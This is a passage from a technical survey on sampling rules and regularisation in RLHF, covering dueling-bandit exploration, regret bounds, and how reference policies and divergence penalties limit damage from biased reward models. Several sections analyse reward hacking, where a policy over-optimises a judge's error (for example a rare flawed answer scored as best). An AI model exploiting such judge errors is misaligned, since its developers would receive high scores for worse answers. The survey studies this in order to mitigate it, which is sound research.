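Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, turn the two-action mixture into an algorithm that doesn't need a prior. The feedback in each round is a noisy measurement of the reward difference between two responses. In each round the learner

1. fits the rewards to all past differences by regularised least squares, and takes the response with the highest estimate as the favourite;
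2. computes δ, the largest amount by which any response could plausibly beat the favourite, given the margin of error for each difference;
3. for every other response, takes g to be its estimated shortfall against the favourite and I to be log(1 + u), where u is the uncertainty of the difference between the two;
4. finds the response z and probability p with the smallest value of (δ + pg)²/(pI);
5. compares the favourite with z with probability p, and otherwise shows the favourite twice and learns nothing.

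The learner from the previous section has accurate estimates of the first two rewards and estimates the third at 0.3. The second response has the highest estimated reward, so g = 0.2 for the third. Comparing the second response with the first is not useful, because the learner already has an accurate estimate of the difference between their rewards.

| Margin of error for the third response | δ | Probability of comparing it with the second |
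|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% |

The learner stops exploring at the point where an elimination rule would drop the third response, but it starts exploring less before then.

The proof bounds the ratio from above by considering a single opponent, the response with the highest plausible reward. For that response, δ + g equals the margin of error m. The algorithm sets m² = c·u, where c depends on the confidence level, and u is at most 3I. Comparing this response with the favourite in every round would therefore give a ratio of at most m²/I ≤ 3c. The algorithm's own choice gives a ratio no larger than this, and counting the regret of both responses raises the bound by a factor of at most 4. For rewards linear in d features, c and the total information are both of order d log T, so the regret of both responses together is of order d√T,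 up to logarithmic factors.

A second bound applies if the best response leads all others by at least some fixed amount. The ratio 4δg/I shrinks with δ, which never exceeds the plausible regret in that round. Dividing both sides by the regret leaves regret proportional to the information gained, so total regret is of order d² log²T divided by the lead. A learner that explored at a constant rate could not achieve this bound.

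The algorithm also needs much less computation than optimising over all pairs. With 100 responses there are 10,000 ordered pairs, and finding the best mixture of two pairs means checking about 100 million combinations. Kirschner and Krause fix the favourite as one half of every pair, so the learner checks only 100 opponents. However, it never compares two other responses with each other, even when that would be more informative.

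The feedback has to equal the reward difference on average, but Bradley–Terry preference labels don't. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the average label is about half the reward difference when the difference is small. For a difference of 1, the average is 0.46 instead of 0.5, so the error is minor in the running example, but for a difference of 5 it is 0.99 instead of 2.5.

### When exploring has a constant price

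The algorithm comes from work on linear partial monitoring, where an action's reward and its feedback can depend on the unknown parameters in different ways. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) describes each action by two known linear maps, one for reward and one for what the learner observes. In a duel between a and b with features φ_a and φ_b, the reward depends on φ_a + φ_b and the observation on φ_a − φ_b. Showing the best response twice therefore gives the highest reward but no information, because the difference is zero.

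Every such problem with finitely many actions falls into one of four classes, in which the best achievable worst-case regret is zero or grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T. Duels belong to the √T class. The difference between √T and T^(2/3) depends on how much regret the learner incurs to gain information. In a duel, choosing a plausible alternative adds regret of at most about its margin of error, so exploration adds less regret as the learner improves. In the T^(2/3) class, the regret from exploration stays constant. Suppose g stays near 1 while the information from one observation is of order δ². The ratio 4δg/I is then of order 1/δ and grows without limit as δ shrinks. However, the cube of the regret, divided by the information gain, stays bounded, and the same kind of proof then gives T^(2/3).

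A bad reference response also adds as much regret in the last round as in the first, so a constant mixture had classical regret of order T^(2/3).

The learner doesn't have to know which class it is in, because Kirschner and colleagues show that the distribution with the smallest squared ratio also has a cubed ratio at most twice the minimum. They also give a shortcut for large action sets, which is to mix the action with the lowest plausible regret and the best single alternative. The resulting ratio is at most 4/3 of the optimum.

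### Duels that cancel additive bias

Kirschner and Krause developed their algorithm for a different purpose, which was to learn from ratings with a hidden error. The learner observes

y = R(x) + b + noise,

where b can change from round to round, and even depend on past observations, but not on the response being rated. A scorer might be generous in one session and strict in the next. One of their own examples is a detector for laser pulses that readjusts its range as the signal grows.

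There are two ways to construct a duel from such ratings. In the two-point version, the learner has both responses rated, one after the other in random order, and subtracts. A constant bias disappears, and the random order ensures that a drifting bias favours neither response on average. In the one-point version, the learner tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two responses to have rated. It records 2y if the coin picks the first and −2y if it picks the second. The average is

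½·2(R(x₁) + b) − ½·2(R(x₂) + b) = R(x₁) − R(x₂),

so a single rating gives an unbiased measurement of the difference.

The one-point version is much noisier. If the bias is at most C and changes by at most D between consecutive ratings, and the noise has variance σ², the variance bound is 4(C² + σ²) for one point and D² + 2σ² for two. With a constant bias of 10 and σ = 1, the bounds are 404 and 2, so the one-point version would need about 200 times as many duels, or 100 times as many ratings. The one-point version remains useful when the bias stays small but may change completely between two ratings.

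In the first simulation, with 20 actions and rewards linear in four features, a standard upper-confidence-bound method did best without bias, followed closely by both dueling versions, but its regret rose sharply when bias was added. When the bias drifted without limit, only the two-point version avoided linear regret. In the second simulation, which used a nonlinear function on a grid of 900 points, the standard method matched the two-point version under a bias that imitated recalibration but again failed under unlimited drift.

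Bradley–Terry labels already depend only on reward differences, so the construction is most relevant to developers who use numerical scores. Neither version removes a bias that depends on the response, such as a preference for longer answers.

### A version for RLHF

In February 2025, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, adapted the idea to preferences between sequences of actions. Each episode has H steps. A fixed baseline policy π0 produces one sequence, the learned policy produces the other, and a Bradley–Terry labeller compares them. The learned policy maximises

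expected value + (λ/2) × information gain.

This is a sum instead of a ratio, but a bound on the ratio also bounds the regret under the sum, because r − λI/2 is at most r²/(2λI) for any regret r and information gain I. The mixing share is fixed. Half of every pair comes from π0, and information affects only the other half.

Learning every detail of a complicated environment would take too much data. Qi and colleagues therefore group similar environments so that confusing two members of a group costs at most ε in value, and the learner only has to identify the group. With K(ε) groups, the Bayesian regret over T episodes is at most

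α√(TH log K(ε)) + Tε + T₀,

where α is at most about H + 1 and T₀ does not depend on T. Bayesian regret is an average over the prior, so it can hide poor results in unlikely environments. For S states and A actions per state, the bound is of order H²√(SAT), up to logarithms. For single-step problems that are linear in d features, it is of order √(dT), leaving out the term for the complexity of the features.

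The weight λ grows like √T. With one step, α = 2, a million episodes and log K(ε) = 100, λ is 200. The learner would then give up the whole reward range of 1 in an episode to gain 0.01 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

The information term has a more serious problem, because it includes the rewards of both sequences, which the learner never observes. Suppose again that the third response in the running example is equally likely to have reward 1 or 0. If rewards have little noise, observing this response's reward would provide nearly one bit, and the information term counts that amount. But the learner only sees a comparison, and comparing the third response with the first, the usual baseline response, provides about 0.041 bits. The learner is still almost as uncertain in the next episode, so the term counts nearly a full bit again. The proof bounds the total by log K(ε), but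 this bound applies only to information that enters the learner's data. Here the total can exceed the bound after two episodes, so that step of the proof doesn't hold as written, though it would for a learner that observed its rewards.

The theorem also assumes that the learner's beliefs eventually concentrate on the true environment. This is a strong assumption for a method meant to explore, because a greedy policy would also do well once beliefs have concentrated. Any delay before then counts toward T₀, which the theorem doesn't bound. The failure that Li and Yan describe, where the reference response nearly always loses, could last that whole time. The regret again leaves out the baseline's responses.

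Computing the groups is hard, so Qi and colleagues also propose an approximation. It adds a bonus to each action's reward. The bonus is larger when the action's outcome varies more across the environments the learner still considers plausible. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) can then maximise the total. The regret bound has the same order, but the bonus leaves out both the label and the baseline response, so it doesn't distinguish informative comparisons from ones whose winner is obvious.

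The bonus can also reward the learner for gaining irrelevant information. Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with a shop that can display any set of products to a customer. Displaying everything is always best, but a learner rewarded for information about the customer's whole ranking keeps removing favourites from the display to see what the customer picks next. Grouping environments by value reduces this waste, but the approximation doesn't use the groups. Qi and colleagues report no experiments with either algorithm.

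### Inverse-gap weighting

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, avoid computing information altogether. Their rule needs only a fitted reward for each of K responses. If the favourite is b, every other response a has probability

p(a) = 1 / (K + γ[R̂(b) − R̂(a)]),

and b has the rest. A larger γ means less exploration. With estimates of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 and γ = 20, the second response has probability 1/(3 + 2) = 0.20 and the third 1/(3 + 16) ≈ 0.05, which leaves 0.75 for the first. The close competitor gets four times the probability of the weak one.

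The form of the weights comes from the regret calculation. Suppose the learner compares b with a response drawn from p, and let e(a) be the error in the estimated difference between a and b. If the truly best response a⋆ trails b by a gap of G according to the estimates, b's regret is at most |e(a⋆)| − G. For any p > 0,

|e| ≤ 1/(γp) + γpe²/4.

The weights make 1/(γp(a⋆)) equal to K/γ + G, so the gap G cancels, and b's regret is at most

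K/γ + (γ/4)·p(a⋆)·e(a⋆)².

The second term is at most γ/4 times the expected squared error on the pair being compared. So a response that the fit underrates either has enough probability for the error to show up in the data, or has a gap that the error would first have to exceed. A similar calculation bounds the regret of the drawn response by twice this amount.

If the squared errors add up to E over all rounds, the total for b is at most KT/γ + γE/4. This bound is smallest when γ = 2√(KT/E), which gives a regret bound of √(KTE). Foster and Rakhlin prove a bound of the same order for ratings. With N candidate reward functions, E is of order log N. Ignoring constants, for three responses, a hundred candidates and a million rounds, the regret bound is about 3,700 and γ is about 1,600. The second and third responses in the example then have probabilities of about 0.6% and 0.08%.

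*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2022) gives a counterpart for general preferences, where responses have no scores and so there is no gap to invert. The method draws both responses independently from one distribution. That distribution may give a response a small probability only if the fitted model predicts that the response clearly loses, on average, to responses drawn from the distribution. The regret counts both responses and is again of order √(KTE), where E now measures errors in the predicted preferences.

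Both rules are designed to keep regret small relative to what the learner finds out. The decision–estimation coefficient, which Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) define in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, expresses this trade-off in general form. Given an estimated model, the learner scores each distribution over actions under every model that might be true. The score is the regret minus γ times the expected squared distance between the observations that this model and the estimate predict. The coefficient is the lowest worst-case score that any distribution can achieve. If it is small, then whenever the learner's regret is large, the observations are likely to reveal the error in the estimate. Total regret is at most T times the coefficient plus γ times the total estimation error. For K unrelated actions the coefficient is of order K/γ, which gives the √(KTE)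 rate again. An information ratio of at most M gives the same kind of bound as a coefficient of M/(4γ), because √(MI) ≤ M/(4γ) + γI. Foster and colleagues also prove lower bounds in terms of a local version of the coefficient, so it describes the difficulty of the problem as well as the performance of one algorithm.

### Adaptive weights and fixed shares

The two-action formula gives a direct comparison. The table keeps g at 0.4 and lists the information ratio as a multiple of 1/I.

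| δ | Best probability of exploring | Ratio at that probability | Ratio with a 10% share | Ratio with a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.088 |
| 0.001 | 0.25% | 0.0016 | 0.017 | 0.081 |

Almost any share works early on, but by the time δ has fallen to 0.001, the 10% share has a ratio about ten times the optimum. Since the regret bound grows with the square root of the ratio, this means about three times as much regret for the same information. Adjusting the share matters much less if only paid labellers see the exploratory responses.

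Adaptive weights depend on the learner's estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose the third response in the running example has reward 1, but the learner estimates it at 0.3 with a margin of error of 0.2, which is too small. Information-directed sampling then sets δ to zero and never compares the third response again. Inverse-gap weighting with γ = 1,600 still compares that response with the second in about 0.3% of rounds, because its weights never reach zero. Sampling a fixed share from π0 also continues to compare the third response, at a rate that doesn't depend on the estimates.

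These guarantees concern ordinary regret, so their √T rates are not directly comparable with the logarithmic rates for Gibbs policies.

### Computing the information gain

Exact computation is possible when there are only a few candidate reward functions, because the learner can update the probability of each one after every label. It is also possible with Gaussian beliefs and Gaussian noise, where the information about the rewards is log(1 + u) up to a constant factor. This second case does not hold for Bradley–Terry labels, because the updated beliefs are no longer Gaussian.

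A common remedy is the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the most probable reward function. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) use it in *POLAR*, a toolbox for tuning walking robots and exoskeletons from people's preferences. When there are many parameters, they still have to restrict the calculation to a subset of settings. Users choose either Thompson sampling, to find a good setting, or information gain, to map preferences over a region. The toolbox does not combine the two in a ratio.

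For more complicated beliefs, Russo and Van Roy estimate regret and information from random draws of the reward function. With too few draws, the learner can miss unlikely possibilities. If the third response has a 2% chance of being the best, 50 draws miss this possibility 36% of the time. The learner then computes an expected regret of zero and doesn't explore.

They also replace the information gain with a simpler quantity, the variance of an action's expected reward as the assumed best action changes. For rewards between 0 and 1, the information gain is at least twice this variance, and the regret bounds for unrelated and linear rewards still hold. In their ten-action simulation, average regret rose only from 18.0 to 18.1.

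The approximation also works for preference labels if we use the probability of winning instead of the reward. Suppose the third response is equally likely to have reward 1 or 0, so that it beats the second with probability 0.62 or 0.38, respectively. Twice the variance of this probability is 0.0300 nats, close to the exact information gain of 0.0303 nats.

For a language model, the learner could estimate this variance with an ensemble of reward models. It would generate a few candidate responses, group the reward models by which candidate each ranks highest, and measure how much the predicted win probabilities differ between groups. With only five models, however, the ensemble will usually miss a possibility that should have a 2% probability. Inverse-gap weighting needs only one reward model and the same list of candidates, but its guarantee then limits regret only relative to the best response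 on that list.

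## What the reference policy protects against when the feedback is biased

The regret bounds so far assume realisability and labels that follow the true preferences. But annotators, human or model, can be wrong in a consistent direction. The reference policy can then limit the harm from these errors, but it can't correct them.

### Noise and bias

In the running example, with true rewards 0, 0.5 and 1, an honest labeller prefers the third response to the second 62% of the time. The other 38% of labels are noise. More data averages this noise out, and the standard error of the estimated reward difference falls from about 0.21 after 100 comparisons to about 0.02 after 10,000.

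Now suppose the judge swaps the second and third responses, labelling as if the rewards were 0, 1 and 0.5. The standard error shrinks just as fast, but the estimate settles at −0.5 instead of 0.5. With η = 5, the fitted policy gives the second response 93% of the time and the third 0.8%. Its KL-regularised value is 0.177 below the optimum in every round, so its regret keeps growing by 177 per thousand rounds. Changing the sampler makes no difference, because the judge gives the same wrong answers whichever policy supplies the pairs.

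Some apparent noise is also bias. If the labeller decides a fifth of the labels by coin toss, the third response beats the first 68% of the time instead of 73%, and the fitted difference between their scores converges to 0.78 instead of 1. The ranking stays correct, but the fitted policy stays too close to π0. But a bias that raises both responses' scores equally cancels in a comparison, as in Kirschner and Krause's duels.

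### Two limits on the damage

Write Δ = R̂ − R⋆ for the error of the fitted reward, from whatever cause. If R̂ lies between 0 and B, the Gibbs policy π̂ makes no response more than e^(ηB) times as likely as π0 does, so

E_π̂|Δ| ≤ e^(ηB) · E_π0|Δ|.

(Kang has e^(2ηB) because his rewards lie between −B and B.) The bound also limits how far true reward can fall. The fitted policy's estimated reward is at least that of π0, since otherwise π0 would score higher on the objective. Under each policy, the average true and estimated rewards differ by at most the average absolute error, so the fitted policy's true reward is at most (1 + e^(ηB)) · E_π0|Δ| below that of π0.

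A linear mixture gives a different limit. Let w be the share of responses that come from the fitted policy, with the rest from π0. (Earlier sections used α for the reference share, so w = 1 − α.) The mixture's true reward is

w · E_π̂[R⋆] + (1 − w) · E_π0[R⋆],

which is at most wB below the reference policy's when true rewards lie between 0 and B. This holds even if an adversary chooses π̂.

To compare the two, take a judge who is right about common answers and completely fooled by a rare one:

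| Answer | Probability under π0 | True reward | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The average error under π0 is only 0.001. The next table assumes the learner has fitted the judge's scores exactly. Its last column shows what would happen if the judge were right that the rare answer is worth 1.

| Policy | Largest possible fall in true reward | True reward, judge wrong | True reward, judge right |
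|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.540 | 0.541 |
| Gibbs, η = 5 | 0.149 | 0.675 | 0.683 |
| Gibbs, η = 100 | No useful limit | 0.004 | 1.000 |
| 10% Gibbs with η = 100, 90% reference | 0.1 | 0.486 | 0.586 |
| Half and half | 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.770 |

The Gibbs policy does well under a strong penalty even though the judge is wrong, because as the penalty weakens, the good answer becomes common long before the flawed one does. Once the penalty is weak, the policy gives the flawed answer almost every time. The Gibbs limit is tighter than the limit for a 10% mixture only when η is below about 4.6, and it is uninformative once η exceeds about 6.9.

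The mixture's weakness is that it always loses a share 1 − w of the fitted policy's potential gain. A Gibbs policy with the correct reward loses at most log(1/p)/η, where p is the best response's probability under π0. For the rare answer, this bound is 0.07 at η = 100, so a weak penalty lowers the expected reward only slightly when the reward model is right.

The Gibbs limit also depends on the judge's mistakes being rare under π0. If the flawed and good answers swap probabilities, so that π0 gives the flawed one 10% of the time, the Gibbs policy with η = 5 has a true reward of 0.215, compared with 0.450 for the reference policy. A 10% mixture would lose only 0.024 relative to the reference policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about KL penalties in general, which limit how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The probability of exploiting the judge's error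 stays small only if both the divergence and that probability under the reference policy are small. If the probability starts at 0.1%, it can reach about 3.7% with a divergence of 0.1 nats and about 22% with a divergence of 1 nat.

The limit that applies depends on which policy users see. Drawing half of the responses from π0 protects users during training. If the developer then deploys the fitted policy alone, only the Gibbs limit applies.

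Resetting the reference policy also weakens that limit. If a developer repeatedly resets it to the current policy and trains again with the same reward, the policy after k stages is proportional to π0 exp(kηR̂), and the factor e^(ηB) becomes e^(kηB). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) derives that k stages have the same optimum as a single stage with a penalty k times weaker, but finds in experiments that resets reach a significantly higher true reward than a single stage does. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes, which an analysis of the final optimum leaves out.

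### Errors with heavy tails

Both limits need bounded rewards. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) drop this assumption and write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the judge's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. If scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε.

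The proof raises the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scales down the rest. These responses score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log[(c/t)/P(U > t)].

For heavy tails, log(1/P(U > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases. Suppose P(U > t) = t^(−3) for t above 1, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, the new policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, which raises the average score by 15 at a divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the increase is still 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. With an exponential tail, the divergence for the same change would be about c = 10 nats, however large t is.

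If true quality has light tails, a policy this close to π0 can't have much higher quality than π0, so the whole increase in the score comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

The Gibbs formula also fails when the scores are heavy-tailed, because its normalising constant, the average of exp(ηR̂) under π0, is infinite for every η. The penalised objective then has no maximum, so strengthening the penalty doesn't help. This doesn't contradict the regret bounds, which assume rewards between 0 and B, but it shows how much they rely on that assumption.

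Clipping the scores restores the bound and prevents the failure, but it can introduce another error when true rewards vary widely. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that clipping a trading program's reward would remove its incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

It is unclear how often real reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search found nothing like the policies in the theorem, but it covered only a tiny part of the space.

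Light tails alone do not make the score safe. If the error X and true quality V are independent and light-tailed, and V is unbounded, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. But independence is doubtful in practice, and Kwa and colleagues show that an error that averages zero does not give the same guarantee. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error has mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The judge is then unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from answers with large errors, whose quality is at most 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this general kind explains why optimising against real reward models eventually lowers quality, even though their scores look light-tailed.

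### Stronger penalties

The chi-squared divergence charges more for large probability ratios:

χ² = E_π0[(π/π0 − 1)²].

If the learner maximises E[R̂] − χ²/(2η), the optimal policy for each prompt is

π(a|x) = π0(a|x) · max(0, η[R̂(x,a) − λ(x)]),

where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio π/π0 is at most 1 + ηB, instead of e^(ηB). At η = 5 that is 6 instead of 148, and at η = 50 it is 51 instead of 5 × 10²¹. The same η doesn't mean the same amount of caution under the two penalties, so a fair comparison has to look at a range of values. For the judge with the rare blind spot, the true rewards are:

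| η | KL, judge wrong | Chi-squared, judge wrong | KL, judge right | Chi-squared, judge right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.610 | 0.683 | 0.614 |
| 20 | 0.837 | 0.823 | 0.906 | 0.833 |
| 50 | 0.362 | 0.887 | 0.960 | 0.901 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.902 |

With the best choice of η, the KL penalty reaches about 0.854 when the judge is wrong, not far behind the chi-squared penalty. But η has to be about right, and the learner can't work out that value from biased labels. Under the chi-squared penalty, the policy keeps using the good answer until η reaches 10,000. The drawback is that it hardly uses the rare answer even when that answer really is the best.

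Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into an offline algorithm in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The algorithm changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π0) with π/π0 + log(π/π0), which corresponds to adding the two penalties. The logarithm keeps every probability positive, whereas the pure chi-squared policy gives the ordinary answer zero probability at η = 50.

With n comparisons from π0, the algorithm's policy falls short of any chosen policy in ordinary reward by at most order √(C/n), ignoring factors for the reward range and the size of the policy class. Here C is the chosen policy's average probability ratio to π0. For standard DPO, the gap can depend on the largest ratio of any policy in the class. Huang and colleagues still assume that the labels follow the true Bradley–Terry preferences and that the class contains the right policy. Their guarantee therefore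 covers errors from having few labels for rare responses, but not errors from a judge who is wrong about them.

A guarantee for biased scores needs some assumption that connects them to the truth. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume a correlation r > 0 between scores and true rewards under the reference policy. Let σ_S and σ_R be the standard deviations of scores and true rewards under π0. For responses to a prompt, their theorem becomes

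(gain in true reward)/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [(gain in score)/σ_S − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both gains measured from π0. A policy whose right-hand side is positive is certain to be better than the reference policy, however badly the judge scores particular answers. In the example r is 0.966. For the chi-squared policy at η = 20, the theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 0.76, and the actual value is 0.82. For the KL policy at η = 100 the right-hand side is negative, so there is no guarantee.

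The theorem suggests a penalty weight of σ_S√(1 − r²) on the square root of χ², so setting the weight requires knowing r. A developer could estimate r by having trusted experts rate some reference responses. But a sample of a hundred responses has a 90% chance of not including the flawed answer, in which case the estimated correlation would be 1 and the penalty weight would be zero.

In the language-model experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, having a penalty mattered far more than which penalty it was. With the best coefficient for each method, the median true reward was 16.94 under the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 under the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty.

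*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) responds directly to the heavy-tail result. It uses the Rényi divergence of order greater than 1, which for order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), and proves that a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the average score finite for a family of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones. For order 2, this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that a policy's average score can't exceed the reference policy's by more than σ_S√χ². In the example with tail t^(−3), the change with a KL divergence of 0.0003 has a χ² of about 10⁸.

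The same calculation shows that the chi-squared penalty can fail as KL did. If P(U > t) = t^(−1.5), the scores have a finite mean but an infinite variance, and the χ² of the change is about c²/√t, which tends to zero as t grows. A finite score also doesn't guarantee good answers. Zhang and colleagues tested their penalty on a small language model after artificially stretching the tails of its reward model's scores. Higher orders of the divergence kept the scores more closely in line with a stronger reward model than KL did. They don't claim that ordinary reward models have such tails.

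Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely as π0 does, so its average error is at most n times the average error under π0, whatever the scores are.

Developers can also make the reward model itself cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model not to overestimate unfamiliar responses, and argues that the KL penalty is then unnecessary. With an ordinary reward model, the policy trained without the penalty did much worse than the one trained with it. This pessimism would not help with a flawed answer that the judge has seen many times and always praised.

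### When the reward class is too simple

Even honest labels can lead to a biased reward model if no function in the class matches the truth. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, assume that some function in the class is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. They study an optimistic learner that receives numerical ratings and adds ζ to its usual bonus. With d for the eluder dimension and N for the number of candidate functions, its regret is of order

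η[d · log(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

The second term grows linearly with the number of rounds because more data does not remove the misfit. Ignoring constants, at η = 5 the term reaches 50,000 after a million rounds if ζ = 0.1, and 500 if ζ = 0.01.

The integral formula from the two-stage proof gives a similar limit for a biased judge. If the fitted reward is never wrong by more than ζ, the variance of the error is at most ζ² under every policy, so the gap is at most ηζ²/2. This limit doesn't depend on coverage or contain an exponential factor, but the bound on the error must hold for every response. The judge in the example has an average error of 0.001 but a largest error of 1, so ζ must be at least 1, which makes the limit useless.

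Hong and colleagues' method requires ζ as an input, although they describe how to try several values when it is unknown. They leave preference labels and heavy-tailed errors to future work.

Knowing the reference policy can reduce one effect of a poor reward class. When no candidate is right, the best fit is a compromise between pairs, and it shifts depending on which pairs happen to be in the data. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, reduce this variation with a method called VRPO. It first trains a more flexible preference model on the labels. It then fits the simple reward model by minimising

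- the usual loss on the labelled pairs,
- minus the loss that the flexible model predicts for those same pairs,
- plus the loss that the flexible model predicts for pairs drawn afresh from π0.

If π0 is the policy that generated the data, the last two terms cancel on average, so they don't change what the learner converges to. In any one dataset, they correct for an unrepresentative sample of pairs. If the flexible model is accurate, the estimate has lower variance.

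In the theory, the final suboptimality gap has a part due to misspecification, a part due to variance, and a smaller remainder. VRPO reduces only the variance part. The misspecification part is the same as for the standard method, however many labels the learner has. VRPO also brings no asymptotic gain when the simple model is correct, because the choice of pairs then doesn't shift the best fit. A biased judge would mislead both models, since both learn from the same labels.

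### Several imperfect judges

Collecting labels from several judges reduces noise, but it reduces bias only if their biases differ. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, measure what a learner can still achieve. In each of K episodes, the learner runs its current policy and a fixed reference policy, each producing a sequence of states and actions. M judges then say which sequence is better. Let p_k be the probability that an ideal judge would prefer the learner's sequence in episode k, and p_k^m the probability that judge m does. Every judge has a deviation budget ω:

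Σ |p_k^m − p_k| ≤ ω, summed over the K episodes.

The deviations can depend on everything that has happened so far. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal probability of beating the reference policy, and it counts only the learner's own sequences. Leaving out factors for the complexity of the problem and a separate term for learning how the environment behaves, the regret is of order

√(K/M) + ω.

Adding judges reduces the first term but not the second. With a million episodes and four judges, √(K/M) is 500, so the two terms are equal when ω = 500, an average deviation of only 0.05 percentage points per label.

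No algorithm can do better than the larger of the two terms, up to logarithmic factors. To prove that ω is unavoidable, Shi and colleagues use two actions, one of which should beat the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and the other with probability 1/2. Instead, all judges choose their labels by tossing a fair coin. This stays within the budget, and the learner cannot tell from the labels which action is better. It therefore picks the worse one about half the time and loses about ω/2 in total.

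If the bias persists, the budget ω must grow with K. In the running example, the judge who reverses the second and third responses misstates the chance that the second response beats a reference response by about 0.10 on average. Over a million rounds, ω is therefore at least 100,000, and the theorem's bound on regret is of the same order. Regret can grow more slowly than K only if ω does, which requires the judges to become more accurate on average as learning continues.

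The fixed reference policy lets the learner evaluate one policy at a time against a constant standard, instead of choosing pairs of policies. The protection against bias comes from the weights in the fit, not from the reference policy, which does not reduce ω. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about when it collected them, because a wrong label there would change the estimate most. An optimistic learner that weights all labels equally and ignores the bias can have regret of order ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With ω = 500 and a million episodes, that is 500,000, compared with about 1,000 for the weighted method, ignoring the same factors.

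The weights and confidence levels depend on ω. If the learner uses an upper limit on ω instead, the regret bound contains that limit, and the guarantee no longer holds if the true ω is larger. Shi and colleagues suggest √(K/M) as a default. The learner can't check this choice from the labels alone, since judges who toss coins look the same as honest judges comparing two equally good options.

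## Results on language models

Most tests of sampling rules on language models follow the design of Xiong and colleagues' 2023 experiments. The developer trains the model by DPO in a few large rounds. Between rounds, the developer generates new pairs of responses, and a reward model labels them. In the hybrid version, one response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference policy π0. In the online version, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, and the best and worst form the pair. Pairing the best with the worst is a heuristic substitute for the exploring policy in Xiong and colleagues' theory.

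In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) adapted the same training code to compare four samplers, one of them new. Three methods from earlier sections have also been tested experimentally: the repeated on-policy batches of Kim and colleagues, SE-POPO by Chen and colleagues, and PbPO by Jia.

| Study | Base model | Prompts | Labels from | Rounds | Repeats |
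|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | 10,000 from Safe-RLHF | Reward model | 3 | 3 seeds |
| Shi and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B | 10,000 from Iterative-Prompt | Reward model | 3 | 3 seeds |
| Kim and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | TL;DR summaries | Reward model | 5 | 5 runs |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback chat | Reward model | 3 | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-SFT | UltraFeedback chat | Reward model | 3 | Not reported |
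| Jia | LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B | 32 per round | GPT-4 | 300 | 3 seeds |

None of these studies had people label the new pairs.

### Why uneven pairs speed up training

Shi and colleagues ask how many gradient updates DPO needs, which is a different question from how many labels it needs. They assume K possible responses with rewards between 0 and 1, a separate parameter for each response, and exact gradients, as if the learner had unlimited labels. Let R̂ = (1/η) log(π/π0) be the reward that the current policy implies. The error for a pair is

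δ(a,b) = [R⋆(a) − R⋆(b)] − [R̂(a) − R̂(b)].

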